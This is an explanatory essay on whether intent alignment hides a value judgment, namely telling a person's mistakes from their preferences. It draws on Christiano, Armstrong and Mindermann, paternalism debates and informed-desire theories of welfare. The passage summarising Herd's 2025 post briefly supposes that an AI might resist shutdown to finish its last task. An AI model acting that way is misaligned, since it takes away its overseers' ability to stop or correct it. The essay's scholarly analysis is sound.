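# Telling a Person's Mistakes from Their Preferences: A Value Judgment Inside Intent-Aligned AI

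## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what a particular person, called its principal, wants it to do. Full value alignment is more ambitious. It requires an AI that itself pursues human values correctly and that people could trust to act on those values without supervision. Many researchers think intent alignment is easier to build.

According to one argument against that view, a useful assistant has to tell which of its principal's choices are mistakes and which express what the principal wants. The principal's behaviour is not enough to distinguish them, so the assistant needs a judgment about what is good or worth wanting. Putting such judgments into an AI, by design or by training, is called value loading, which intent alignment seemed to avoid.

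### What "what H wants" means

The usual definition of intent alignment comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This describes A's motives, not its competence. Christiano compares A to a human assistant who is doing their best for H. Such an assistant can misread an instruction or overlook a side effect that H would hate. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned.

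In Christiano's example, A goes to the shop for apples because A believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the question of whether A is trying to do what H wants. On the de dicto reading, the answer is yes, because A is guided by the aim of doing "what H wants", even though A is mistaken about what that is. The de re reading asks about the thing H actually wants, so the answer is no, because A is trying to get apples rather than oranges. Christiano intends the de dicto reading. He grants that the de re reading would be defensible, but it would bring in many problems that he thought less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

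On the de dicto reading, intent alignment looks easier than value alignment because its designers need no theory of value, only a way to direct the AI at a person. Seth Herd's *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* describes an intent-aligned AI's goal as a pointer to someone else's goals. He defines value alignment as creating a sovereign AI whose values are close enough to humans' for our liking, and mistakes in those values would be hard to reverse. A pointer can be only roughly right at first, because the person it points to is still there to explain, object or order a shutdown.

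Christiano wrote that words like "trying" are hard to apply to a machine, and that "what H wants" is even more problematic. He considers clarifying that phrase, and putting it in a form that could guide an AI, part of the alignment problem. Without that work, he thinks, nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants.

In the discussion under the post, a reader suggested that doing what H wants was a moderate degree of alignment, and that satisfying H's "true" or "normative" values was a much higher one. Christiano saw no such gap, because by "want" he meant a hard-to-define idealization, and adding "truly" was just emphasis. The reader thought this was bound to confuse people, since in everyday speech what someone wants is what they currently take themselves to want. The reader has a point about everyday speech, but Christiano's definition rules out an easy way around the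 difficulty. If "want" covered only what H is asking for at this minute, an assistant could get by with no view of H's errors. An idealized want leaves out at least some of those errors, so somebody has to know what they are.

### Dana's dinner

The apples and oranges case is easy because asking H a single question would clear it up. Dana's case is harder. Each morning she plans to cook, but each evening she orders takeaway. An AI assistant controls the shopping, so at some point in the day it must either fill the fridge or leave it empty.

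Even if the assistant had watched Dana for a year and could predict both the plan and the order without fail, those predictions would not determine what it should buy. The evening order may be the mistake, because she is tired and gives up something she cares about. The plan may be the mistake, because every morning she overestimates how much energy she will have at seven that evening. Or she may be making no mistake, and in the morning she likes the thought of cooking while at night she likes takeout noodles. Vegetables are the right purchase in the first case and probably end up in the bin in the other two.

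In the field's terms, the assistant knows Dana's policy, a complete description of what she would do in every situation. It lacks an error model, an account of how and when her behaviour departs from what she wants. Even an assistant fully devoted to "what Dana wants", read de dicto, has no target until something determines whether the morning or the evening counts.

### The five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

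1. Useful help sometimes departs from what the person does or says.
2. To depart from it in the person's service, an assistant needs an error model.
3. The person's behaviour does not fix the error model.
4. What does fix it is a normative assumption: an assumption about what counts as reasonable choice, or as worth wanting, that observation of behaviour cannot supply.
5. The normative assumptions needed are substantial, comparable to those of full value alignment.

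Conclusion: intent alignment contains a hidden value-loading step, and is no easier than full value alignment on that account.

The first four premises are enough to establish the hidden step, but the conclusion "no easier" also requires the fifth. A critic can accept the first four and still hold that the step is small. The words "on that account" also limit the conclusion, because intent alignment might still be easier for some unrelated reason, such as corrigibility, an AI's disposition to keep its principal in control and accept correction.

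### Going beyond instructions

Companies that build assistants already accept the first premise. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) introduces a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The company wants them to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and to understand human intentions and values, so that they can judge well where the instructions run out. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, goes into more detail. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options. One who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out any others it notices, because the programmer presumably wants the whole program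 to work.

These are gentle departures from the letter of a request, and hardly anyone would object to them. But Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to attend to a principal's final goals, to users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and to their long-term flourishing, all without being paternalistic. For Dana these considerations pull apart. Her immediate desire at seven is takeaway. Her final goal may be to become someone who cooks. Autonomy favours letting her order; flourishing, perhaps, favours a full fridge. The constitution leaves the balance to Claude's judgment, in keeping with its authors' general preference for judgment over fixed rules. (Anthropic also wants Claude to have good values of its own, so the document is no pure specimen of intent alignment. It does show how far beyond literal obedience ordinary helpfulness already goes.)

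Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) would allow only small departures from the literal instruction. It proposes an AI that learns what people tend to mean by what they say, without trying to learn what they deeply want. Herd compares this AI to a good employee who, even if quite certain that the boss deep down wants a vacation, would not arrange a month's cover without asking first. Such an assistant would ask Dana and buy what she told it to buy. But Herd's employee also departs from the literal instruction. When told to increase sales of one model, the employee avoids any plan that would reduce sales of another, because the boss might not want that. So a modest form of premise 1 holds even for the most obedient kind of assistant, and the remaining question is how much that form requires.

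### Why prediction is not enough

The second premise draws most on another essay by Christiano, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The essay examines a natural plan for controlling AI, which is to observe what a user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to make the world better by those preferences. Christiano finds the plan promising. To isolate what worries him about it, he imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and the user's complete policy, a lookup table of what the user would do after any sequence of observations. The AI must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the user wants. This is the "easy" version of the problem because it removes the practical limits on data and computation, and he considers it wide open.

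In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better model. That standard is a problem here because the most accurate model of Dana is a perfect copy of her, and a copy in charge of the shopping would buy vegetables in the morning and order noodles at night, exactly as she would on her own. Christiano writes that perfect accuracy takes us to mimicry "and no farther". To do better than Dana, an assistant must sometimes act differently from her. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because it specifies which parts of her policy to throw out and, by implication, which to keep.

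The usual techniques also can't learn an error model from data, because they select for predictive accuracy. Accuracy can't distinguish a theory that treats the evening order as a lapse from one that treats it as her real preference, since both predict that she orders the noodles.

The error models that Christiano found in use were simple. Some added random noise to the observations of an expert's behaviour, and others assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. Such models can handle an occasional slip, but Dana places her order every evening and makes her morning plan just as regularly, so a model of random slips would have to count both as her preferences. Christiano objects more generally that humans are not rational agents with some noise on top. The most likely answer to what the human brain is really optimizing is "reproductive success", which doesn't help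 with buying groceries. Cognitive science might one day give a better answer, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question was never well defined.

An assistant might try to avoid needing a catalogue of errors by giving Dana more information and time to think, and then serving whatever she chose. This is a sensible proposal, but it still contains a short error model, on which hasty or ignorant choices are mistakes and reflective choices are not. Someone had to decide to give reflection that authority. Applied to Dana, the model probably favours the morning.

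### Who decides what counts as clickbait

Premise 3 rests on a theorem that even a complete policy is compatible with conflicting accounts of what a person wants. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on this result, shows what it means for ordinary engineering in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*. He imagines a social network trying to reduce clickbait. The programmers collect some examples, check how users engage with them, and train a neural network to find posts with similar engagement. They sort the results by hand into clear clickbait and clear non-clickbait, retrain the network, and occasionally audit its output. Armstrong thinks this could well work.

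A team that wanted to detect photographs of dogs would work in much the same way, but whether a photograph shows a dog is a more or less objective fact. Clickbait, on Armstrong's rough definition, is something a person is likely to click on but "wouldn't really ultimately want to see". The log of clicks contains only the person's behaviour, not their preference. The programmers add their own assumptions about what people really want, often without noticing, every time they pick an example, label a borderline post or fix what looks to them like a bug.

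Armstrong does not think this disqualifies them. Humans make very similar assumptions about one another because they share an evolutionary history, and he considers it largely valid for programmers to rely on their own. But he expects those assumptions to extrapolate badly to new conditions and to need patching with further assumptions, and he warns of cases where programmers and users differ. The example is good evidence that something besides behaviour enters the system. It may not be a value judgment, though, since a shared habit of reading other people might be closer to a skill than to an ethical view.

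### How much is needed

Premise 5 is the most open to challenge of the five, and Armstrong gives it only lukewarm support. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, he states flatly that any simple definition for telling biases from preferences will fail if it doesn't appeal to human judgment. He then asks how many assumptions an AI would need before it could learn the rest from the large amount of data people produce. He feels that a few would probably be enough, though maybe more than some optimists believe.

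*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) comes closer to the full conclusion. Its author, who presents the case as a confusion and invites correction, starts from the requirement that an AI follow instructions. Instructions are ambiguous, so the AI must resolve each ambiguity itself or ask. Answers contain new ambiguities, so at some point it must stop asking and act. When instructions conflict, it has to settle the trade-offs as its developers would, including in cases they have never met. It also has to recognize and refuse requests for things that would be terrible by the developers' own standards. The author contends that an AI that takes this far enough is working out its developers' coherent extrapolated volition, a term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and that if it does less, its aims will eventually diverge from theirs.

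Herd partly agreed, replying that long-term intent alignment is "pretty much incoherent" because people have few long-term intentions for an AI to align with. He defends only the short-term kind, in which the AI follows instructions as the person meant them. The author answered that short-term alignment has the same problem. If a disgruntled programmer hijacks the channel that carries the AI's instructions and the AI obeys, it was never tracking its developers' intent, but if it refuses, it must have some way of judging their intent apart from the instructions it receives.

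In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd says he now considers his approach harder than he first thought, but still probably easier than full value alignment. He changed his mind because an AI might resist shutdown to finish its last task, it may be unclear who the principal is, too many people might command powerful systems, and training may mix several goals. None of these difficulties concerns the line between a mistake and a preference, so his change of mind does not directly support premise 5.

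The case for "no easier" also depends on how broad the assistant's job is. Christiano grants that in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, people behave rationally enough for a simple error model to work. He doubts that such a model will work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Stocking Dana's fridge falls somewhere in between. To do it well, an assistant needs a view about her dinners that goes beyond her order history but falls well short of a theory of the human good.

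## What makes a choice a mistake

A mistake is a choice that falls short of some standard. Dana's takeaway order falls short of her morning plan, and the plan itself may have been unrealistic about how much energy she would have at seven. Even if both are true, someone still has to decide which standard counts. It could be what she intended as she acted, a goal she plainly has, a rule of good reasoning, or somebody's view of what is worth wanting. The value judgment required ranges from very little, when Dana is held to her own intention, to a great deal, when she is told that she wants the wrong things. Most everyday mistakes fall somewhere in between.

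### From slips to wrong wants

If Dana means to order one portion of noodles and taps the button twice, she has made a slip of execution. The test is whether she disowns the act as soon as she notices it, without new information or time to reflect. An assistant that asks "Did you mean two?" relies only on the intention she already had.

Recognizing a false belief about the options takes a little more information. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to make one with petrol, which he believes is gin. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, cites this as a case where the only error is a belief about the means to a fixed end. Knowing what is in the bottle and what the man wants to drink is enough to show the error. The obvious test is to tell him it is petrol and see whether he still pours.

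*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems influence people's preferences, focuses mainly on this kind of error. Under its rule, the system must not, on average, leave any belief that shapes a person's preferences more mistaken than before. The system may also correct such beliefs where the evidence is reliable. The rule measures error against "an appropriate evidential standard", and the proposal acknowledges that judgments about factual error can themselves be uncertain. This uncertainty hardly matters in the petrol case, but it could matter a good deal when the facts about a diet are disputed.

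A person can also have all the facts and draw the wrong conclusion from them. A roulette player who has watched eight blacks in a row bets on red because he thinks red is due. On a fair wheel with 18 red pockets out of 37, the chance of red is about 49 per cent after any run. One could show him this by comparing his forecasts with the results of a few hundred spins, or by explaining the probability theory. The standard here is a norm of reasoning, but hardly anyone disputes it, and his wish to win gives him a motive to accept it. Dana's plan may contain a related error. If she expects to cook on most evenings but has managed it on one in ten, her forecast is bad whatever anyone thinks of home cooking.

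Whether a failure of attention is a mistake depends on what the person should have noticed as well as what they did notice. Suppose a traveller books the cheapest flight without noticing that it includes a nine-hour overnight stop. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) points to two kinds of evidence that could help here. Eye-tracking data can show whether people looked at the options, and factual questions with checkable answers can show whether they understood the choice. Eye-tracking might establish that the traveller never looked at the line about the stop, but not that she should have, since nobody reads everything and skipping the small print is often sensible. Her reaction when she sees the line is better evidence, because it shows whether the stop mattered to her.

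In a failure of self-control, a person knows the facts, reasons correctly, pays attention, and still does what she had resolved not to do. The usual test is whether she made a resolution beforehand and regrets the act afterwards. Her resolution and regret are evidence of a mistake, but they come from the same person at other times, and the impulse was hers too. Calling Dana's noodles a failure means ranking her preferences when she plans above her preferences when she eats. Regret doesn't always count in favour of the plan, either, since people also regret years of needless restraint.

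Finally, someone may understand what they want, pursue it effectively, and want the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives the example of a motorcyclist who really does prefer the wind in their hair to greater safety. We can't judge this choice a mistake by the rider's own goals, because those goals are what is in question. We would need an account of what is worth wanting. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. It concludes that these questions have no purely technical answers.

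### Mill's bridge

Political philosophers have long argued about which of these mistakes an outsider may act on. They use "paternalism" to mean interfering with someone against their will and for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines an official who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill thinks the official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river."

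Mill allows less interference when harm is possible but not certain, because only the person crossing can judge whether his reasons are worth the risk. The official should then only warn him, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

Even in the clear case, the official assumes, from what people are generally like, that the man would rather not end up in the water. He doesn't infer this from the man's behaviour, since the man is walking towards the danger. The example feels easy because almost everyone would make the same assumption.

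The bridge example also illustrates the difference between soft and hard paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then.

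The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the soft position its best-known defence. His *Legal Paternalism* describes the opposing principle as one that justifies state coercion to protect people from harming themselves or, in its extreme version, to guide them towards their own good whether they like it or not. According to Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that preventing harm to the person choosing is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition if the choice is voluntary enough, but always is if the choice is less than substantially voluntary.

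Much then depends on what makes a choice voluntary. According to the teaching notes *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, Feinberg counts conduct as non-voluntary when it comes from misinformation, neurosis or clouded judgment, or when the risk is so unreasonable that one can presume the conduct isn't voluntary. The aim is to assess whether a choice is voluntary without judging whether it is wise, but an observer who relies on that presumption has to judge the choice foolish before inferring that the person can't have meant it. Thaddeus Pope, who thinks hard paternalism is sometimes justified, charges Feinberg with stretching the definition of soft paternalism to cover interference that is actually hard paternalism. An assistant that flagged any sufficiently unwise order as a probable error would be open to the same charge.

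Another distinction is between mistakes about means and mistakes about ends. A means paternalist interferes only when people pursue their own ends in ways likely to defeat them, whereas an ends paternalist will also interfere with the ends themselves. The encyclopedia calls these positions weak and strong paternalism. If a driver prefers safety to convenience, a means paternalist may make her wear a seatbelt. Means paternalism differs from soft paternalism, though. If the driver values her safety and knows the accident figures but voluntarily leaves the belt off, a soft paternalist must leave her alone, while a means paternalist may still make her wear it.

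### Three hard cases

An assistant might try to correct only factual mistakes about means and leave values alone. The encyclopedia illustrates this rule with a man about to jump out of a window. Other people may hold him back if he expects to float down unhurt, but not if he is jumping because he values spontaneity. Most people's reasons are harder than his to classify as factual beliefs or values.

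A smoker says she wants to quit and then lights another cigarette. If quitting is her goal, smoking is a mistake about how to reach it, and a helpful assistant leaves cigarettes off the shopping list. But she may enjoy smoking and talk about quitting because she feels she ought to, or to avoid arguments at home. The medical facts may not settle which is true, because she already reads them on every packet. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critique of the philosopher Richard Brandt, describes a twenty-year-old smoker who knows that fear of dying from lung cancer will be overwhelming at sixty, but finds sixty too far away to worry about. This smoker knows the facts and gives the distant harm little weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a harm forty years away has about 31 per cent of the weight of the same harm today, and at 10 per cent a year it has about 2 per cent. Medical research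 can establish how likely the cancer is, but not which discount rate a person should use.

Caution about money raises a similar problem. An investor turns down an even chance of doubling her savings or losing a quarter of them, which would leave her 37.5 per cent richer on average. If she refuses because she thinks the loss is much likelier than the gain, she has a false belief. If she simply dislikes risk, economists might describe her with a utility function such as u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where w is her wealth and a larger γ means a stronger aversion to risk. With γ = 2, the gamble is as good to her as a certain gain of 9 per cent, so she should take it. With γ = 5, it is as bad as a certain loss of 11 per cent, so she is right to refuse. Both values meet the consistency requirements of expected-utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, so neither counts as a mistake under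 that theory. An assistant that talks her into such a gamble must either think her γ is too high or believe that she isn't really so cautious. Her other choices may show how cautious she is, but if they conflict, the assistant has to decide which to rely on.

In the third case, an adult believer refuses a life-saving blood transfusion because she believes God forbids it. If her refusal rests on a belief about what God has commanded, she resembles the man who expects to float, but if it expresses devotion, she is closer to the one who prizes spontaneity, though with far more at stake. An assistant meant to correct only factual errors would have to decide whether there is a God who forbids transfusions. Many people who are sure there is no such God would still not feel entitled to overrule her, and the law has its own tests for when anyone may.

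*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, depends on much the same line between facts and values. Under its classification scheme, an assistant that corrects a factual error is resisting distortion. An assistant distorts a user's value judgments if it changes their sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their "authentic values". Telling the believer that no such commandment exists could count as correcting an error or as distorting a value judgment, depending on whether one takes the commandment to be a claim of fact or of value.

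### What a person would want with full information

One way to avoid these disputes is to adopt a full-information account, on which what is good for someone is roughly what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. Such an account would specify what the idealized "want" in Christiano's definition of intent alignment means, and it appears to need no values except the person's own.

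Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) turns the idea into a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett describes and criticizes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. The person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Brandt rules out prestige, rewards, evaluative language and even induced relaxation, because any of these could bring in someone's values. He counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive the process, and rational otherwise. He then proposes to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

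Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses the informed self differently. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and who makes no errors in reasoning about means. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position, not what A+ wants for A+. The two can differ because, for example, A may badly need more information while A+ has no use for it.

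Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't realize it, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even knowing how unappealing he would find them. Railton holds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and that the informed wish only reflects those facts.

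This works well for Lonnie, whose goal is clearly to feel better. People whose goals would change as they learned more are a harder case.

### Objections to the informed self

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people may have no reason to care what informed versions of themselves would want for them. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of a person who freely tells her friends their faults. To understand how this feels to them, her informed self must have an empathy that she lacks. She may be unmoved by what that self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order the pie that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would choose.

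Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible. Only a certain sort of person can appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and it takes a different sort to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone changeable enough to appreciate both might have no character left on which to base a preference between them.

Railton's account has a partial answer, because A+ advises A on how to live as A, taking A's existing tastes into account. But Railton himself notes that giving someone the information needed to correct their interests may alter the psychology one set out to measure. Among other defenders, Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of what moves her, so an informed self can take account of them. Norlin thinks Rosati raises vexing problems but doesn't show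 that such an adviser is impossible, and suggests limiting its information to what the person is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that my informed self could reasonably want for me only what depends on information it could reliably convey to me.

Shemmer's limit suits an assistant, which can at least explain its advice. But if the adviser doesn't know everything, someone has to decide how much knowledge is enough.

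Sobel objected in a 1994 paper that nobody could take in all the information, because some experiences rule out others. A person who has already had many kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone. An informed self that samples possible lives one after another remembers the earlier lives while living the later ones. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument by the writer gwern, also covers an informed self that forgets each life before starting another. That self's separate verdicts may conflict, and some further procedure has to combine them.

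The order of learning can matter in more ordinary cases too. If Dana spent a month taking a cookery class and then a month trying every restaurant nearby, she might end up with different tastes than if she had done them in the reverse order. Railton hopes to reach A+ through a series of small, predictable changes in belief, but grants that this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

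Defenders can answer that an account of someone's good needn't rank every possible life. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for A. In his reconstruction, Gwern rejects the demand that the informed self never err, and a reader suggested in reply that lives may be incomparable when differently informed selves disagree about them. This seems reasonable as a theory of what is good for people, but it's less useful to an assistant that still has to choose what to buy.

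The last objection concerns the reason for idealizing desires at all. As Sobel reports it, David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) uses the example of a watch. We change the battery because the time is independent of what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right and there would be nothing to fix. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why we should correct them first. Enoch suspects that philosophers who idealize desires are patching their theory to give the answers they want.

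Despite his earlier objection, Sobel defends the practice. Someone running an ice-cream tasting might cleanse people's palates between flavours to find out which they like best, without having any view about which they ought to like. Information has the same role because it gives people an accurate forecast of what an option would be like. Without one, they want the option only as they falsely imagine it. This is a good answer, and it covers Lonnie and the man with the petrol, but it doesn't cover everything "clear thought" usually includes. An accurate forecast doesn't determine how patient or cautious to be, or whether a desire at seven in the evening counts for less than one at seven in the morning.

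Brandt tries to do without such standards. Some desires take hold so firmly in early life that no information would remove them, and Brandt accepts that they count as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who knows all the dangers then has a rational desire to eat, and that an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends has a rational desire to drink. Brandt can keep his procedure free of values only by accepting these verdicts, because rejecting them requires a standard for how a desire ought to respond to the facts. The instruction to present the information "at an appropriate time" is also awkward, because the choice of hour might decide which of Dana's desires survives.

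Fumagalli defends a more modest version that requires accurate information and considered judgment but not omniscience or perfect consistency. How much information a person needs may vary with the person and the choice. He reports the charge that "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" are "inescapably normative" ideas, and concedes that attempts to reconstruct informed preferences typically depend on normative assumptions about welfare. He doesn't consider this a special defect of informed preferences, because welfare is partly an evaluative notion on any theory. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means an assistant can't use the theory to avoid making such assumptions.

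### Facts, goals and norms

According to Premise 4, a normative assumption determines the error model. Slips and simple false beliefs require only a minimal assumption. The man with the petrol bottle has an evident goal, and drinking petrol would not achieve it. An assistant must still assume that he wants a drink rather than that particular liquid, but people with different ethical views would assume the same. The roulette player's error depends on a norm of reasoning that his own goal gives him reason to accept.

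The premise is much stronger for self-control, patience and caution, where informed people can reject a proposed standard without contradicting themselves. It is strongest where the complaint is about someone's ends. Dana's assistant can start with the easy part, showing her how rarely she has cooked after planning to. If she understands this and still wants vegetables every morning and noodles every night, the assistant has no false belief left to correct but must still decide whether to fill the fridge.

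## Why behaviour cannot show which choices are mistakes

Designers cannot avoid choosing a standard for Dana by looking for one in her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of her behaviour would not show which of her choices are mistakes. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation of her behaviour would not help, although scientists resolve many similar problems that way.

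The paper appeared in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and researchers still rely on it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites it when stating that nobody can infer people's preferences from behaviour alone.

### Planner and reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two components. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including sound reasoning, biases, habits and lapses. Mathematically, it is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, π, so p(R) = π.

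A decomposition of a policy is any pair of a planner p and a reward function R that together reproduce it. If an assistant had the right decomposition of Dana's policy, it could keep R, which describes what she wants, and replace p with a better planner.

Like Christiano in his "easy" version of the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so any remaining uncertainty can't come from a lack of data. Their observer also knows how the world responds to every action. The policy even includes what Dana would say if someone asked her at ten at night whether she regretted the noodles, because answering is also an action.

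The first half of their Theorem 1 is:

*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.*

The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. It returns π when given R, which is all the theorem requires. So every possible account of what Dana wants, however strange, fits everything she would ever do.

The second half starts from the planner instead. If a planner can produce a given policy, then by definition some reward function makes it do so. A researcher who assumes a mistaken theory of how Dana makes decisions may therefore still find preferences that fit her behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the theory is right.

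The result doesn't depend on the planner used in the proof, which may seem unfair because a person whose wants have no effect on their actions hardly seems to want anything. Suppose Dana has two options in each situation and likes one more than the other. She always chooses either the option she likes more or the one she likes less. Her behaviour therefore matches a planner that picks the better option in some situations and the worse one in others. This planner's choices do depend on what she wants, and it amounts to the ordinary claim that she sometimes chooses well and sometimes badly.

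### Five readings of Dana's day

Suppose Dana chooses between cooking and ordering takeaway in two situations, morning and evening. Her policy is to cook in the morning and order takeaway in the evening. Each row below gives a reward function and a planner that together produce exactly this behaviour.

| Reading | Morning: cooking | Morning: takeaway | Evening: cooking | Evening: takeaway | Planner |
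|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices are wanted | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Picks the better option both times |
| The evening is the error | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Picks the better option in the morning, the worse one in the evening |
| The morning is the error | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Picks the worse option in the morning, the better one in the evening |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows the routine whatever the rewards |
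| She always does the opposite of what she wants | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Picks the worse option both times |

All five pairs make the same predictions, so no future observation will favour one over another. Most people would dismiss the last two rows at once and argue about the other three, but the theorem gives no grounds for dismissing any of them.

Economists have a similar difficulty. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) quotes a review in which Douglas Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky write that many models of how people choose can explain the same or similar behaviour. In their experience, agreeing on the right model can be extremely difficult "even when the choice mapping is known." A choice mapping is roughly what computer scientists call a policy.

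### What more observation can settle

Computer scientists knew long before 2017 that the same behaviour can fit different wants. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward function from what it does, usually assuming that it acts optimally or nearly so. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided the known ambiguities into two kinds.

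Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity representational. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant or changing the unit does not affect which option is best. This is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A constant reward function, under which every outcome is equally good, fits any behaviour, and they put it in the same class.

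The other kind, which they call experimental, arises because an agent's behaviour in one environment may be optimal for several quite different reward functions. If Dana chooses rationally, her evening order shows that she prefers takeaway to cooking, but not by how much. An experimenter could find out by raising the delivery charge until she stopped ordering. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can freely vary how actions lead to outcomes can remove this ambiguity completely with fairly few experiments. Varying the agent's patience can also work. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reports a numerical test in which one optimal policy was not enough to recover the true rewards. With a second policy, optimal for an agent that cared much less about the future, the rewards could be recovered up to a constant.

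These methods depend on knowing that the agent chooses well. Suppose Dana stops ordering when delivery reaches £8. If she is rational, takeaway at that price is no longer better for her than cooking. But the charge may have made her break a bad habit, or she may be irrationally stingy about delivery and have given up a meal she would have loved. The experiment adds a fact about her policy, and each explanation can fit that fact with a small change to its planner. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat unknown irrationality as a separate kind of ambiguity, which watching the agent in more environments may not reduce.

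With moderate assumptions about how a person chooses, an observer can learn some of their preferences from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best but not how much the viewer values the others. If it instead assumes that a particular formula links the viewer's current estimates to the probability of each choice, and that those estimates converge on the truth, it can learn how much the viewer values every option. The observer sees only a list of the viewer's choices in both cases, so the difference comes from the assumptions.

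*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof that a longer record may not help. If two possible worlds would produce exactly the same archive of someone's behaviour, but the person prefers different actions in each, any procedure that uses only the archive must respond in the same way in both. If it picks the right action for one world with probability 0.7, it can pick the right action for the other with probability at most 0.3. In at least one of the two worlds, it is therefore wrong at least half the time. The paper adds that learning someone's preferences may still be possible, but more of the same data can't supply information that was never in it.

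*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, read records of a user's actions and guessed which of two types of user had produced them. Its accuracy stayed between 48.8 and 50.7 per cent, about chance level, whether the records covered 25 rounds of interaction or 400. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen a setting in which their own theorem rules out identifying the user's type from actions alone.

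Looking inside the agent helps somewhat more, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine whose whole program is known. It presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then it presses another. The same program fits three interpretations. The machine may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides that preference, as coercive brain surgery might override a person's. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it to do so, as a person might be freed from tiresome social obligations. Or the switch may change what it wants.

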